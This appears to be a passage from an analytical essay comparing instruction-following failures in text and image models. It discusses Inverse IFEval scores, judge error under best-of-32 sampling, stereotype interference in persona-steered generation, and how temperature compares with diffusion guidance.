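ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives Inverse IFEval scores for later models. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest (80.9), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (79.6) and ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro (78.9). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.4 and GPT-5.2 72.3. If the scoring is comparable, the best result rose by only about five points from the 2025 tests. The card gives no separate scores for each kind of instruction, so the remaining failures could come mostly from faulty questions rather than ignored instructions.

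Many failures occur on tasks the model is able to do. When Zhang and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt and kept the best, four of the five models they tested scored around 90 or higher. Generating several answers to a prompt resembles redrawing an image from different starting noise.

However, repeated attempts give the judge more chances to pass a failure by mistake. If each failure had an independent 2% chance of passing, a model that always failed would appear to succeed at least once in 32 attempts on 48% of prompts (1 − 0.98³²). The true ceiling may therefore be lower than 90.

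Low scores don't prove that training habits caused the failures either, because putting exactly three typos in a sentence is also harder than writing it normally. But Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked 5th on IFEval and 15th on Inverse IFEval, which suggests that weak ordinary instruction-following isn't the whole problem. *ReFormBench* (2026) has a better design for testing formatting. It first records each model's unprompted format and then asks the model to change it, which separates the model's actual habits from those that researchers assume it has.

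### Whether text and image failures have the same cause

Persona-steered generation is the text case most likely to share an explanation with the image failures. Models could express an opinion when the prompt gave only the opinion, but did so less often when the prompt also named a group that seldom holds it. Similarly, Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw a bag but sometimes left it out when the prompt added "in Africa". IMPLICIT-Bench found the same kind of gap between requests that agree with a stereotype and requests that contradict it. In each case, a name's usual associations seem to compete with the rest of the prompt.

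The evidence about training is stronger for images, because Roos and colleagues controlled how often each digit appeared with each colour. Liu and colleagues used surveys to measure how often groups hold certain opinions, not how often those groups and opinions appear together in training text. To run a similar experiment with text, researchers would train small models on invented groups and opinions, change only how often they occur together, and then request the rare combination.

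The conversations about users' interests support a shared explanation less directly. Steering showed that internal information about the user's group affects the answers, much as changing a prompt's embedding affects a picture. However, a stated fact can also fade as a conversation goes on, and an image model that receives the whole prompt at once has no comparable delay. After six neutral rounds, the probe still identified the stated gender about 94% of the time in Gemma and Llama, but only 44% in OLMo. Stereotypes therefore explain most of the loss in Gemma and Llama, while OLMo lost much of the information even without them.

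Inverse IFEval shows a similar outcome, but the cause is probably different. The habits it tests, such as using lists and commenting code, come largely from examples that developers chose to teach those habits, whereas image generators learn to put pyramids in pictures of Egypt from captions that nobody selected for that purpose. A prompt rewriter that adds detail to every request may be a closer parallel to a chat model that formats every answer as a list.

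Image and language models also generate their output differently. Image models often use guidance, which can exaggerate a lean. Language models have a setting called temperature, *T*, which can do the same. The program raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a man has stated his gender, but the model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 40%. At *T* = 1 it writes "she" 60% of the time, and at *T* = 0.25 about 84% of the time, the same figures as in the Cairo monuments example of guidance.

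Neplenbroek and colleagues always used the most probable word, so a model that slightly favoured "she" would write it every time. This could have made small leans more visible, but it could equally have hidden them when the correct word was slightly more probable. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found in early trials that lower temperatures did not significantly improve steerability. Unlike guidance, a low temperature favours the word that is already most probable, whether it follows the prompt or the stereotype.

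Unlike the image network in a diffusion model, a text model can also check a request before answering. A language model placed in front of the image network could do this check, as in Huberman and colleagues' method. But Claude's answer about the cup shows that noticing a conflict isn't enough, because the model must also give the stated request priority.

These gaps can't show whether text or image models are more prone to this failure, because the test cases were chosen differently. Liu and colleagues' 9.7-point gap comes from opinions chosen for how much groups differ on them in surveys, while Qwen-Image's 43.8-point gap comes from scenes chosen because the model already had a strong default. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same combinations, such as a wealthy Eritrean family or an office worker in Cairo in 1975, and have the same people judge whether each story and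 picture kept every stated detail.
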